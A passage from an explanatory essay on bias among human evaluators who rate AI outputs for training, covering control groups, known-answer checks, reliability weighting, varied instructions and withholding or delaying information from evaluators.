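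These remedies may be uncommon in practice. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) observes that language model developers largely ignore misreporting and average the feedback.

### Finding and reducing the bias

A developer can measure the effect of a lesson by randomly leaving some evaluators untaught and having both groups judge the same items. In the bias and variance example, the taught group's average score would be off by 0.2 points more than the untaught group's. With 50 scores from each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.16, so a 0.2-point difference would be easy to miss. With 400 from each, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the difference would be clear. The developer has to choose the untaught group before the first lesson because people can't unlearn it, and the ultimatum game results suggest that a lesson's effects may outlast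 the instructions.

Such a comparison shows how much the lesson changed people's answers but not whether it improved them. Items with known answers can show that, if the developer chooses them well. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that judge video, made 10% of its annotators' items trivially easy and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one. This catches people who aren't paying attention, but someone who distrusts all citations because of a lesson would still pass.

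*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a subtler check for feedback from ordinary users. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This requires no answer key, but it could discount feedback from users who have a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are less wordy.

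A test for bias from a lesson should include cases where that bias would lead to a wrong judgment. After a lesson on invented citations, for example, evaluators could judge answers whose citations look odd but are real. If the lesson raised the share of good answers they reject from 10% to 20%, a developer would need about 200 judgments each from taught and untaught evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

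Statistical corrections are less useful against a bias that evaluators share. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that assumes every comparison has a hidden true preference and estimates each annotator's reliability from patterns of disagreement. If seven out of ten evaluators have learned to distrust citations, the method could easily treat those seven as reliable and discount the three who judge citations correctly.

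Varying the lesson can reduce a shared bias. Suppose a developer writes five versions, each with a bias of about 0.3 in a random direction, and divides the evaluators equally among them. The expected squared bias of the average falls from 0.09 to 0.09/5, or 0.018. Teaching then beats no teaching for groups of up to 93 evaluators instead of nine. The versions would have to differ in ways that affect the bias, such as which examples they use and whether a success or a failure comes first. If a team misunderstands the chatbot and only rewords its lesson, all five versions would contain the same error.

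Leaving out information that the judgment doesn't require is often the simplest way to avoid these biases. An evaluator choosing the more accurate of two answers needs to know how to check a citation, but not which model is newer or how the models scored on a benchmark. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or, failing that, measuring people's expectations so that researchers can account for them. They acknowledge that hiding the name won't help if people can recognise the model from its style.

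Developers can also delay information instead of withholding it. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators judged whether an AI agent's action would leak sensitive information or leave out something important. They saw an AI's analysis only after submitting and explaining their answers, and could then revise what they had written. This protects the first answer from anchoring, and a developer who keeps both versions can see how often the analysis changed people's minds. Delaying works better for information about a particular item than for a general lesson, which evaluators will remember when they judge the next item.

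Developers should share some information even if it may bias evaluators' answers. Evaluators can't meaningfully agree to the work, for example, unless they know that they are training an AI. How the developer combines their votes is easier to leave out, and a lesson can still explain how a choice will be interpreted. But evaluators who have authority to decide on the public's behalf, in Coyne's sense, have the same claim as any voter to know how their votes count. For them, a developer would do better to publish the counting rule and choose one under which evaluators gain little by exaggerating.
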